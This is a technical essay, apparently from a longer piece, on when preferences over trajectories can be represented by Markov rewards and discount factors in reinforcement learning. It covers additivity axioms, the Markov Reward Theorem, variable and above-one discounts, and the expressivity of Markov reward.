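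The extra strength comes from letting C and D differ, because the difference between them can be used to measure how much the agent prefers A to B. In the balance goal example, suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent makes its second choice (heads) or receives some other outcome (tails). The agent can have L on heads with C on tails, or R on heads with D on tails, where D is better than C by 0.3. If the first move was L, a second L is worth an extra 0.5, so the agent picks the package with L despite the worse result on tails. If the first move was R, a second L is worth only an extra 0.25, so the agent picks the package with R. The agent ranks its futures in the same order after either first move, but the strength of its preference changes, which additivity forbids.

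Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's proof that the multipliers must equal 1 takes only a few lines. Take a transition t and a trajectory τ that can follow it, and toss a fair coin. "Heads τ, tails nothing" and "heads nothing, tails τ" are the same lottery, so the agent is indifferent between them. Additivity permits us to put t in front of the heads outcome on both sides, and the indifference has to survive. This leaves "heads t then τ, tails nothing" against "heads t, tails τ". In utilities,

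½( r(t) + m(t) u(τ) ) = ½ r(t) + ½ u(τ)

so m(t) = 1 whenever u(τ) isn't zero. (If every possible τ has a utility of zero, the multiplier makes no difference and we can set it to 1 anyway.)

In the two-choice example, additivity gives a simple test:

u(LL) + u(RR) = u(LR) + u(RL)

The points goal passes with 3 on each side. The balance goal fails with 1.25 against 1, and the repeat goal fails by more, with 2 against 0. If we halve both sides, we can run the test by asking a person whether they are indifferent between an even chance of LL or RR and an even chance of LR or RL. In both lotteries, the first choice is L half the time and so is the second. The lotteries differ only in how the choices are paired, which doesn't matter to an additive agent. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that this coin-toss condition, stated for all trajectories through a common state, can replace their additivity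 axiom if we keep memorylessness. They also note that a version of it appeared in R. F. Meyer's 1976 work on preferences over time. Economists had several theorems about additive utility by then, but those assume that any first part can be combined with any later part, and most combinations of transitions don't form a trajectory.

The question has to be about gambles, because additive rewards can rank certain outcomes correctly and still misrank gambles. For the balance goal, a reward of 0 for each L and −1 for each R gives LL, LR, RL and RR totals of 0, −1, −1 and −2, which puts them in the right order. Suppose the agent must choose between LR for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of LL and a 60% chance of RR. The expected balance is 0.5 for LR and 0.55 for the gamble, so the agent should gamble. But the expected total reward is −1 for LR and −1.2 for the gamble, so an agent maximizing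 reward would choose LR.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also suggest a practical check: whether one could optimise each part of a trajectory separately while ignoring the parts already fixed. They add that passing this check isn't sufficient. In the balance goal, for example, L is best at each choice whatever happens at the other, but the goal still isn't additive.

Ordinary discounting can pass this test and still fail the full axiom. With a discount factor γ, the points goal has utilities of 1 + 2γ, 1, 2γ and 0. These pass for every γ, because the second reward shrinks equally after either first move, so we could simply call that reward 2γ. But the full axiom also covers trajectories of different lengths, as when the coin-toss proof compares t with nothing, and a γ below 1 fails there. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore treat the discount as part of the environment instead of part of the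 preferences. A process with a 10% chance of stopping after every step gives the same expected total, without discounting, as an endless process with γ = 0.9.

Additivity makes an agent's preferences easier to learn. The axioms cover futures that begin in any state, which is a lot to ask someone about. Under additivity, it is enough to know the agent's preferences over trajectories from one fixed starting state. The utility of a future that begins in another state equals the utility of any trajectory from the start to that state followed by that future, minus the utility of the trajectory alone.

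### Path-obliviousness

Some goals concern only where things end up. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, and contrast them with gymnastics, figure skating and diving, where the manner of the performance counts. Their path-obliviousness axiom has the same shape as additivity, but allows us to exchange the whole trajectory and even its starting state, as long as the chances of ending in each state stay the same. Utility then reduces to

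u(τ) = φ(end state) − φ(start state)

where φ, the potential function, assigns one number to each state. In the proof, utilities are already additive, because path-obliviousness implies additivity. Pick a state s₀ from which the agent can reach every other state, and define φ(s) as the utility of getting from s₀ to s. It makes no difference which route we use, since the axiom makes all routes between the same two states equally good. The utility of going from one state to another is then the difference between their potentials.

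The points goal is additive but not path-oblivious. LL and RL both pass through the middle state and finish with the same move, so they end in the same place, but LL has a utility of 3 and RL has a utility of 2. Under path-obliviousness, the first choice couldn't matter. Any trajectory that returned to its starting state would also have a utility of zero, so the cans that Sutton and Barto's robot collects between one full charge and the next couldn't matter either, unless the state included a count of them.

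Abel and Ho connect that last property to a 1999 result of Ng and colleagues on reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for intermediate progress. The added rewards are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if they are differences of potentials. Abel and Ho's example is a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, also tries to beat the previous day's time. If the runner gets a point for each minute gained and loses nothing for getting slower, alternating between 60 and 70 minutes on a training route earns 10 points every second day forever. If the runner also loses a point for each minute lost, the points cancel over each cycle.

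### Temporal γ-indifference and the Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues do not use the controlled Markov process. In their set-up, a transition is one observation and one action, a history is any finite sequence of transitions, and the goal is a preference relation over lotteries on histories. They define the goal before the environment, which only limits which lotteries the agent can bring about.

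Their starting point is that preferences between gambles can express how much better one thing is than another, without any mention of utility. Saying that A beats B by as much as C beats D amounts to being indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. Uneven odds can express any other ratio. The temporal γ-indifference axiom uses this to require that putting a transition t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number γ(t), between 0 and 1. Write ∼ for indifference. For all lotteries A and B and every transition t,

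p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ∼ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A, where p = 1/(1 + γ(t)).

Let t be a day stuck at an airport, A a holiday in Paris and B a holiday in the remote village. If γ(t) = 1, the odds are even, so when a coin toss sends the traveller to Paris or the village, they must not care which holiday the lost day precedes. An impatient traveller would rather have the delay before the village, because waiting reduces the value of whatever comes next, and the loss is greater for Paris. For this traveller, if γ(t) = ½, a two-thirds chance of the delay followed by Paris, with the village otherwise, is as good as a two-thirds chance of the delay followed by the village, with Paris otherwise.

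The Markov Reward Theorem is that preferences satisfy the VNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) for each transition such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

with u(ε) = 0, and the expected value of u ranks all lotteries over histories. To derive the equation, let A be a single history h, let B be the empty history, take utilities on both sides of the axiom and multiply through by 1 + γ(t). The rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor. We can't shift them, because u(ε) = 0 ties them to the prospect of nothing more happening. This is why adding 2 to every reward in the maze changed the goal.

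The proof from temporal γ-indifference is short because the axiom already contains most of the conclusion, including the assumption that a discount exists for each transition. Memorylessness refers to no numbers, and the multiplier follows from the VNM theorem. Memorylessness is probably more useful for judging whether it is reasonable to require that rewards can represent preferences, while temporal γ-indifference better shows exactly what a given discount commits the agent to.

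Bowling and colleagues filled a small gap in the proof in a December 2026 revision of the paper. The 2023 version showed that Markov rewards satisfy the new axiom for pairs of single histories, but the axiom concerns lotteries over histories. The revision adds a lemma that extends the recursion from histories to lotteries.

Given the VNM axioms, Bowling and colleagues' axiom is equivalent to additivity if γ(t) = 1 for every transition. They state that it is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any non-negative number, but their proof assumes that γ(t) is above zero, and the equivalence fails at zero. After a transition with γ(t) = 0, the agent is indifferent between all futures, whereas memorylessness requires it to keep ranking them as before. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, fix this by restating memorylessness so that, after each event, either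 the agent's ranking of futures stays the same or all futures become equally good. They call an event terminal if it makes all futures equally good.

Terminal events don't have to end the process. Suppose the agent in the two-choice example wants to go left at least once, so that LL, LR and RL are worth 1 and RR is worth 0. This goal fails the sum test (the sums are 1 and 2). It also fails the original version of memorylessness, because an agent that has already gone left is indifferent about its next move. Rewards and discounts can still produce the correct returns if a first L has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0, a first R has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1, and a second L has a reward of 1. But the discount of 0 means that nothing else can matter to the agent after a first L.

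One remaining difference is that Bowling and colleagues cap the discount at 1, while Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's multipliers can be larger, as with the training course that doubled the value of everything after it. Pitis had already used a longer list of axioms in 2019 to argue that discounts should vary with the transition.

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the rewards by questioning the agent. It ranks every transition taken once and every transition taken twice in a row, then finds the break-even gambles that convert the ranking into utilities. A transition's reward is its utility when taken once. Since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t) r(t), the discount is u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. If taking a transition once is worth 4 and taking it twice is worth 7, γ(t) is 0.75. If a transition's reward is zero, the formula divides by zero, and one would have to put some other history after the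 transition instead. With 100 transitions, the algorithm needs only about 200 histories, however long the agent lives. It assumes that the preferences satisfy the axioms and doesn't test whether they do.

### Comparing policies that never stop

The axioms deal with finite histories, but many processes never end, so Bowling and colleagues compare two policies by the lotteries over histories that they produce after n steps. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some n onward, its lottery is always at least as good. They interpret "maximising the expected sum of rewards" in the same way, with expected returns after n steps in place of lotteries. The theorem guarantees that the two comparisons agree at every n, so they also agree in the long run.

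Suppose there is no discounting, and one policy earns 1 per step while another earns 10 at the start and then 0.9 per step. The second is ahead for about 100 steps, after which the first stays ahead, so the rule ranks the first higher. The rule works even when the totals don't converge, so it covers average reward as well as discounted reward and tasks that end.

Bowling and colleagues' "eventually always" rule has some odd consequences. If one policy's running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0, … and another's goes 0, 1, 0, 1, …, neither is ever permanently ahead, so the agent can't compare them, even though its preferences over histories are complete. With γ = ½, a policy that earns 2 immediately and nothing afterwards has the same discounted return as one that earns 1 at every step. The two policies tie under the usual definition, but the first is better under Bowling and colleagues' rule because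 the second is slightly behind at every finite time. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh instead take the limit of the utilities and assume that it exists. Abel and Ho describe the "eventually always" rule as natural but "just one choice". The rule is a separate assumption from the five axioms, so someone could accept the axioms and still reject it.

### The agent's goals and the designer's

The preferences may instead belong to a designer, whose observations may differ from the agent's. In that case, Bowling and colleagues apply the same axioms to histories of the designer's observations. If the designer's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a reward that depends only on the designer's latest observation.

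That reward may not look Markov to the agent. Suppose a designer wants a cleaning robot not to vacuum while a guest is asleep, but only the designer can see the guest. The designer can score each moment without memory, using only whether the robot is vacuuming and whether the guest is asleep. The robot, however, gets a penalty for vacuuming on some occasions but not on others, in what looks to it like the same room.

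Bowling and colleagues have the designer discount rewards before sending them, to keep the usual arrangement in which the agent receives a single number at each step. If a transition has a reward of 1 and a discount of ½, repeating it produces the signals 1, ½, ¼ and so on. The designer has to keep track of the running discount, and the agent receives a smaller reward each time it repeats the same transition. Bowling and colleagues also consider it plausible to send the reward and the discount separately, but then the agent receives two numbers at each step instead of the single number in the reward hypothesis.

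The claim that a Markov reward exists is always relative to someone's observations. A designer's preferences may seem to depend on history given what the robot observes, yet be Markovian given what the designer observes, particularly if the designer's observations include a record of the past.

### What additivity rules out

Additivity means that early and late events are neither complements nor substitutes. Suppose the first L is learning Japanese and the second L is moving to Japan. Each is worth more with the other, so u(LL) + u(RR) is greater than u(LR) + u(RL), and someone with these preferences would rather toss a coin between both and neither than have exactly one of the two. The repeat goal is the extreme case, where a choice has value only in combination with another. *Global Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such positive interactions synergies and gives negative interactions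 equal treatment. In both cases, the value of visiting a state depends on which other states the trajectory includes, so fixed rewards for individual states can't capture it.

Negative interactions are common in engineering. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks with diminishing returns, such as monitoring biodiversity, designing experiments and covering an area with sensors. A place is worth less to a survey if the agent has already visited similar places.

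Multipliers generally can't represent diminishing returns from repeat visits, because a multiplier scales down the value of everything that follows, not just later visits to the same place. Suppose a survey robot can visit a north meadow, where a first visit is worth 1 and a second is worth 0.5, or a south meadow, where a first visit is worth 0.8. The robot initially prefers north, but after visiting north it prefers south, 0.8 to 0.5. This reversal in its ranking of futures violates memorylessness as well as additivity. Diminishing returns fit an affine-reward MDP only if the earlier event reduces the value of all later ones in the same proportion.

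These goals are consistent with expected utility, and a trajectory utility function can represent them, but optimizing for them is generally harder than solving an ordinary MDP. According to *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), it is NP-hard in general even to approximate the best solution when rewards apply to whole trajectories, so there is probably no efficient method that works in all cases. Under extra assumptions, researchers have found good approximations, some of which replace the problem with a sequence of ordinary MDPs.

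Health economists use an additive goal for real decisions, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Each health state has a weight, with 1 for perfect health and 0 for being dead, and an outcome's value is the sum of the time spent in each state multiplied by that state's weight. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) sets out what this assumes about preferences. The weight of a state doesn't depend on how long the patient spends in it, so the measure leaves out both getting used to an illness and being worn down by it. The measure also assumes that patients are risk-neutral about length of life, and so indifferent between one extra year for certain and an even chance of two extra years or none.

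A patient might spend each of two decades either in full health or in a state with a weight of 0.5. Two good decades count for 20 QALYs, one of each for 15 in either order, and two poor ones for 10. Both sides of the sum test come to 30 (20 + 10 and 15 + 15), so the patient should be indifferent between a coin toss that makes both decades good or both poor and the certainty of one good decade and one poor one. Many people would presumably take the certainty, to avoid the risk of twenty years of illness. Turner and colleagues report that the assumptions behind QALYs came out of attempts to derive the measure from expected utility theory, much as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive additive rewards. Turner and colleagues call these assumptions restrictive and describe newer methods that relax them, including one that drops risk neutrality and keeps the ordinary QALY as a special case.

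## Whether one fixed discount factor is enough

The Markov Reward Theorem allows each transition to have its own discount, while the standard MDP uses a single discount factor γ for all transitions. Economists found conditions that lead to a single factor long before AI researchers took up the question. The dispute is mostly about whether a rational agent has to accept those conditions.

### Stationarity

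Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied preferences over endless streams of consumption, with no chance involved. Write αx for the outcome α now, followed by the stream x one period later. Koopmans's stationarity condition is that

αx is at least as good as αy exactly when x is at least as good as y.

Stationarity means that if two streams share a first outcome, dropping it and moving everything else forward by one period doesn't change their ranking. Suppose a traveller prefers one week in Paris this summer to two weeks next summer. If we add ten identical summers before both options, the traveller must still prefer one week in the eleventh summer to two weeks in the twelfth, but many people would switch. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, call stationarity the most critical empirical condition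 in the model. They note that violations of it prompted interest in alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount between neighbouring periods depends on how far off they are.

To produce a fixed discount factor, the theorem requires both stationarity and what Bleichrodt and colleagues call initial-tradeoff independence, which means that how an agent ranks pairs of outcomes for the first two periods doesn't depend on what comes later. Given these and some technical conditions, the value of a stream is a sum of single-period utilities, discounted by one constant γ between 0 and 1.

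Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, showed how much depends on the second condition. Epstein applied stationarity to lotteries over streams and also required that current consumption never change the ranking of later gambles. The utility of consuming c now and then receiving the stream y is then

U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c) U(y)

where the discount B(c) may depend on what the agent consumes. To make B constant, Epstein had to add the reverse requirement, that later consumption never change the ranking of gambles over the first two periods.

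That requirement is much less attractive. In the earlier example, the long holiday has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.1, and the training course has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 2. If a job worth 0.4 follows, the holiday is better, at 1.04 against 0.8. If a job worth 1 follows, the course is better, at 2 against 1.1. A fixed discount factor would rule out this reversal, but choosing a course for the sake of the job it leads to doesn't look irrational.

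### Preferences over prospects

Pitis brought the question to reinforcement learning in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent there ranks prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy for everything afterwards, and the policy may depend on the history. Pitis avoids bare trajectories because chance has already played out in them. If a trajectory risked a visit to a dangerous region and got away with it, someone judging it has to decide whether to count the risk. (Prospects have their own drawback, which is that people find them hard to compare.)

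Before stating any axioms, Pitis assumes that the ranking of prospects doesn't depend on the time or on the history, which does the work that memorylessness does for trajectories. Then come seven axioms. The first four are the VNM axioms, restated in terms of strict preference and applied to lotteries over prospects. The other three concern planning:

5. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if two policies produce exactly the same process from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them there. What a policy would do in situations that can't arise doesn't count.
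6. Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for the future the same way just before an action as it does just after, while it is still waiting to see which state results.
7. Horizon continuity: take two policies, follow one for n steps and then switch to the other. As n grows, the utility of doing so approaches the utility of never switching.

Dynamic consistency makes the agent's ranking of plans before an action agree with its ranking afterwards. By the same step that produced the multiplier from memorylessness, any action a in state s and any later plan Π then satisfy

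U(s, a then Π) = r(s, a) + γ(s, a) · E[ U(s′, Π) ]

with γ(s, a) positive. Nothing ties the discount at one state and action to the discount at another, and nothing keeps it below 1 at every step. Horizon continuity only requires enough discounting in the long run. An ordinary MDP with a fixed γ below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, but the axioms don't imply a fixed γ.

### The cliff

An agent walks forever along the side of a cliff on three parallel paths. Pitis gives the low path a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Four walks that mix the paths also have utilities, and the last column of the table shows the result of trying to fit all these utilities with a fixed discount factor of 0.9.

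| Walk | Utility | Value with γ fixed at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low forever | 100 | 100 |
| Start on middle, go down to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start on middle, stay one step, then go down | 70 | 70 |
| Start on high, go straight down to low | 70 | 70 |
| Start on high, stay one step, then go straight down | 60 | 60 |
| High forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle forever | 0 | −20 |

The mixed walks determine the rewards. One step on the high path followed by a walk worth 70 must be worth 60, so 60 = r + 0.9 × 70 and r is −3. Staying on the high path forever is then worth −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30. On the middle path, 70 = r + 0.9 × 80, so r is −2 and staying forever is worth −20. Both values are wrong, and their order is reversed, since the agent was supposed to prefer the high path to the middle one.

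Choosing another γ doesn't help. Delaying by one step lowers the value of leaving by 10 on either path, from 70 to 60 on the high path and from 80 to 70 on the middle one. With a fixed discount, that drop equals (1 − γ) times the difference in value between leaving now and staying forever, so this difference is the same on both paths. Because leaving now is worth 10 more from the middle path than from the high one, staying forever on the middle path must also be worth exactly 10 more, for every γ below 1.

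In the real preferences the gaps are 20 and 80, so 1 − γ must be 10/20 on the high path and 10/80 on the middle path, which gives discount factors of 0.5 and 0.875. A reward of 25 per step on the high path makes staying there worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and a reward of 0 per step on the middle path makes staying there worth 0. The other three moves can keep a discount factor of 0.9, with rewards of 10 for a step on the low path, −10 for going from middle to low, and −2 for going from high to middle. These rewards and discount factors reproduce every utility in the table.

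These preferences can be understood by reading a discount as a chance of stopping, an interpretation that Grand-Clément notes goes back to the 1950s. The agent then has a 50% chance per step of falling off the high path and a 12.5% chance of falling off the middle one, and its preferences are an ordinary response to that danger. A defender of fixed discounts can therefore add a fourth state for having fallen, put the risks into the transition probabilities, and use a plain sum of rewards. But if nobody actually falls, and the agent just cares less about what happens after a step on the high path, the new probabilities misdescribe the cliff.

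### A fixed discount that gets only the best policy right

The fixed-discount column is correct for every walk in which the agent stays put at most once and then heads down. Pitis proves that this is general. Let U\*(s) be the utility of behaving optimally from state s, and U\*(s, a) the utility of taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, set

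r(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ · E[ U\*(s′) ].

Pitis calls the result the optimizing MDP. The policy that is optimal under the true preferences is also optimal in this MDP, and its value there equals its true utility. For each γ, only these rewards match every U\*(s) and U\*(s, a). The rewards of −3 and −2 on the cliff come from this formula.

So an agent that finds the best policy loses nothing by using a fixed discount. The fixed discount also gives the right value for a single mistake, provided the agent behaves perfectly from then on. But it gives the wrong value for repeated mistakes. On either path, each step of staying put loses 10 compared with leaving. With a fixed discount of 0.9, an endless series of these losses adds up to 100 on both paths. With the true discounts, it adds up to 20 on the high path, where the discount is 0.5, and 80 on the middle path, where it is 0.875.

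Suppose an agent starts on the high path and learns to jump to the middle, but never discovers the second jump. It can stay on the high path forever or jump to the middle and stay there. With the variable discounts, these options are worth 50 and −2. In the optimizing MDP they are worth −30 and −20, so the agent jumps. It correctly maximises its reward over the options it knows, but under the variable discounts it ends up much worse off than if it had stayed on the high path.

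Pitis suggests that preferences suited to general-purpose use might be so complicated that every intelligent agent, human or artificial, falls short of the optimal policy. If so, what matters in practice is how suboptimal policies are ranked. An agent that gets closer to the optimum in the optimizing MDP isn't necessarily better off. Pitis derives a formula linking the loss in the optimizing MDP to the true loss. In finite problems, the true loss is a linear function of the losses in the optimizing MDP, but this function mixes the losses from different states and weights them differently.

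The direct remedy is to give the agent a discount along with each reward, but the right discount is hard to choose. Raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10%, and the right number also depends on how finely the designer divides time into steps. Pitis also suggests letting the agent choose a goal first and then pursue it with a separate MDP, in the hope that people can rank goals more accurately than detailed plans.

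### Discounts as part of the task

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed variable discounts for practical reasons. The discount γ(s, a, s′) is between 0 and 1 and can differ for each transition. Each reward is multiplied by the product of the discounts on all earlier transitions, so a discount of 0 excludes all later rewards from the return. This ends the episode even though the environment keeps running. For example, suppose there are three states in a row, each step has a reward of −1, and the move from the last state leads back to the first. If that move has a discount of 0 and the others have a discount of 1, an agent that goes straight through from the start gets a return of −3, and the designer doesn't need to add an artificial final state.

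White tested this on a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger. Each step carries a penalty of 1, except a successful pickup or drop-off, and turning adds a small penalty that doubles when the passenger is aboard. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the delivery had no effect on how the taxi drove to the passenger. The taxi arrived with few turns but facing the wrong way, and scored −8 for the whole trip. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the delivery had some effect on the first half of the trip, and the taxi scored −7.7.

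A badly placed discount can distort a goal as much as a badly chosen reward. In another run, White attached the discount of 0 to the state of being at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, instead of to the act of picking up. The taxi never delivered anyone and kept driving away and coming back, because each return cut off all future negative rewards.

Pitis presents the seven axioms as a justification for this kind of model, but Pitis's discount depends only on the state and action, while White's also depends on the resulting state. If chance decides between two next states and the discount is 0 for one and 1 for the other, the agent ignores the first when planning before the action. Just after the action, it gives both their full weight, which violates dynamic consistency. The axioms on trajectories still permit such discounts, because temporal γ-indifference applies to each completed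 transition separately.

### Whether a discount can exceed 1

A discount above 1 means that an event makes everything after it matter more. R. F. Meyer in 1976 and Epstein in 1983 both concluded that no rational agent could have one. Epstein's argument uses the recursion U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c) U(y), where B(c) is the discount applied to the stream y that follows c. If B(c) is 1.2 and two streams differ in utility by 1, putting c in front of both increases the difference to 1.2. Doing so fifty times increases it to about 9,100. The difference grows without limit as c is repeated, but Epstein's continuity assumption implies that utility is bounded. A further step rules out a discount of exactly 1.

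Pitis replies that the argument relies on trajectories that may be impossible. Nobody needs an opinion about a chess game in which White plays e4 at every move. In a variant of the cliff example, an agent that tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle half the time, and a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2. If the agent heads down to the low path after slipping, a walk worth 80, the utility X of trying to stay up satisfies

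X = 25 + 1.2 × ( 0.5X + 0.5 × 80 )

so X is 182.5. The discounted rewards of an agent that stayed up forever would add up to infinity, but the chance of that is zero. The agent remains on the path with probability one half, so the multiplier that matters is 0.6.

Who is right depends on what we require the agent to rank. Long runs on the high path have some probability, and their utilities have no upper limit. If the agent has to rank every lottery over trajectories, including those with infinitely many prizes and any probabilities, someone could construct one with infinite expected utility. If it only has to rank what policies can bring about, the problem needn't arise. An unintended consequence of Koopmans's theorem has the same source. Koopmans required preferences over all streams, which forced utility to be bounded. When Bleichrodt and colleagues limited the theorem to streams with a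 finite discounted value, the restriction disappeared. This seems to me to favour Pitis, because boundedness came from the choice of what to rank, and few people would have proposed it as a principle of rationality.

Economists use discount factors above 1 in models of interest rates and government spending. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, cite a model in which the factor is temporarily 1.02. Their main condition is that, over some fixed number of periods, the expected product of the discount factors is below 1 from every starting state. They prove that under this condition the Bellman equation still holds, an optimal policy exists and the usual algorithms converge. Suppose the factor is either 1.02 or 0.9, drawn independently each period with equal chances. The average is 0.96, and the condition holds. If a single coin toss at the start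 fixed the factor forever, the average would be the same but the condition would fail, because an agent stuck at 1.02 would never discount future rewards. The paper assumes that the agent can't influence the discount factor, but the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) also covers factors that depend on the agent's actions, under a similar long-run condition.

### Trajectories that never end

Discounting is one of three common ways to score an endless process. Another is the plain total, which needs a guarantee that the rewards stop. *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives two standard conditions: there is a final state that the agent can't leave and where it gets no reward, and every policy is certain to reach that state eventually. The maze that gives a reward of +1 per step fails the second condition because an agent can stay inside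 forever.

The third is the average reward per step in the long run. By this measure, earning 1 per step again beats earning 10 at the start and 0.9 per step afterwards. With discounting, the second option is better when γ is below about 0.989, and the first is better when γ is above it. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how, in any finite MDP, the possible values of γ divide into finitely many intervals, and the set of optimal policies stays the same throughout each one. A designer can therefore get the best policy with any γ in the right interval, but the intervals' endpoints depend on the environment.

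Average reward ignores anything that happens in a finite time, so an agent could waste its first million steps without lowering its average. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) notes that if the agent can get from every state to every other, the best average is the same wherever it starts. Average reward then can't express a preference for a better starting point. It also violates horizon continuity. If an agent follows a good policy for n steps and a bad one forever after, its average is that of the bad policy, however large n is.

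In *Utility versus Reward function*, Stuart Armstrong examines when a utility over whole histories has an equivalent reward. The two are equivalent if the agent knows how many steps it will take. If the process is endless, every bounded reward with discounting gives a bounded utility, but he finds that some bounded utilities don't come from any bounded reward with discounting. Lack of memory doesn't explain this, because he lets rewards depend on the entire past.

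Armstrong again sets each reward to the change in utility, but now measures utility as the expected utility if the agent follows a default policy from then on. Suppose utility is 1 if the agent chooses action *a* forever and 0 if it ever chooses *b*, and the default policy is to choose *b*. After any finite history, the default gives a utility of 0, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to choose *a*.

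This shows only that the construction fails with that default. If the default is to choose *a*, expected utility stays at 1 until the first *b*, so the reward is a penalty for the first *b*. But the later that *b* comes, the larger the penalty must be to offset discounting, and it grows without limit. No bounded reward with a fixed γ below 1 can represent this utility, because choosing *a* for n steps and then *b* must be worse than choosing *a* forever by the same amount for every n, while discounting shrinks the effect of everything after step n towards zero as n grows.

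Horizon continuity also excludes this utility. But someone who cares about never once breaking a vow has roughly this goal, and it isn't obvious that they are irrational. A bounded reward of 1 for every *a* would make keeping the vow optimal, but it would also give a vow broken after fifty years nearly the same value as one kept for life. The optimizing MDP has the same problem with second-rate policies.

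### Discounting that depends on the past

A variable discount still can't represent someone whose taste for consumption depends on what they are used to. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives axioms for such preferences when the last period is known. The agent ranks pairs of a history and a plan, so it can compare the same plan after a good past and after a bad one.

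Haskell's first two axioms are that this ranking is complete and transitive, and that it is continuous. Haskell's version of dynamic consistency differs from Pitis's. It requires that if one plan will look at least as good as another whichever state comes next, it must look at least as good now. In the last period, the ranking must follow a given value for each complete history. More consumption now is better if later consumption adjusts to leave the future equally good. The amount the agent consumes now doesn't affect how it ranks risky futures, again with those futures matched in utility. A further assumption guarantees, among other things, that every risky future has an equally good one whose utility is the same in every next state.

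Together these give the representation

U(h, c, f) = W( h, c, M(h, u′) )

where h is the history, c is current consumption and f is the plan for later. For each possible next state, u′ gives the utility of continuing with the plan. The function M reduces those utilities to one number, and W combines that number with current consumption. If M is the ordinary average and W is u(c) + γM, we are back at discounted expected utility. In general both functions may change with the history, and W needn't have anything resembling a discount factor.

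This again requires a value for every history if taken literally, and ten possible levels of consumption over twenty periods give 10²⁰ consumption histories. Haskell therefore merges two histories when they end in the same physical state, any given plan has the same utility after either one, and they remain equivalent whatever happens next. Each group of merged histories becomes one state in a new state space, the coarsest on which the recursion still works. A version of the Bellman equation holds on this space, and a policy that solves it is optimal among all history-dependent policies.

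How much computation merging histories saves depends on the preferences. In one of Haskell's examples, the agent enjoys only consumption above a habit level, which moves part of the way towards each period's consumption. Suppose the habit starts at 10 and moves halfway each period. Consuming 20 and then 10 moves it to 15 and then 12.5. Consuming 10 and then 15 also leaves it at 12.5, so the agent can forget which sequence occurred. The habit level replaces the consumption record, and if we round it to 100 levels, each physical state needs only 1,000 comparisons per period. For other preferences, there may be no equivalent histories to merge, so the method saves nothing. The state also has to grow if the past limits what the agent can do as well as affecting what it wants. Haskell leaves processes that never end for later work.

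## Tasks that no reward on the given states can express

Variable discounts widen the range of preferences that rewards can represent, but each reward still depends only on the latest transition. One way to study this limit is to treat rewards as a language for describing tasks and ask which tasks it can describe. Abel and Ho compare rewards and tasks to syntax and semantics. A reward function gets its meaning from the preferences over policies that it produces, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two functions that produce the same preferences mean the same thing.

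### Alice, Bob and three kinds of task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learner, Bob, to perform a task. Bob maximises expected discounted reward and takes no other instructions. Alice knows the controlled Markov process and the discount factor, and looks for a Markov reward that conveys her task. Bob's policies are deterministic and Markov, and Alice compares them by their value from the starting state.

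A task could simply be an optimal policy, but Abel and colleagues think this leaves too much out. Their example is a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" doesn't settle whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still forever. They therefore let Alice state her task in one of three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must give all of them the same value from the start, and every other policy a lower one. In a looser version, acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each one beats every unacceptable policy.
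- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. This can express tasks such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

The paper's main theorem is that for each of these kinds of task, some environment contains a task of that kind that no Markov reward can express. Not every environment contains such a task. If there is only one state and one action, Bob has only one policy, so any reward will do.

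### Two tasks without a reward

The simpler counterexample has a left state, where Bob starts, and a right state that he never reaches. Alice accepts only the policy that takes the second action on the left and the first action on the right. The policy that takes the second action in both states has the same value as Alice's whatever the rewards are, because Bob never collects a reward on the right. A reward of 1 for each action that agrees with Alice's policy makes that policy optimal, but no reward can make it the only optimal one.

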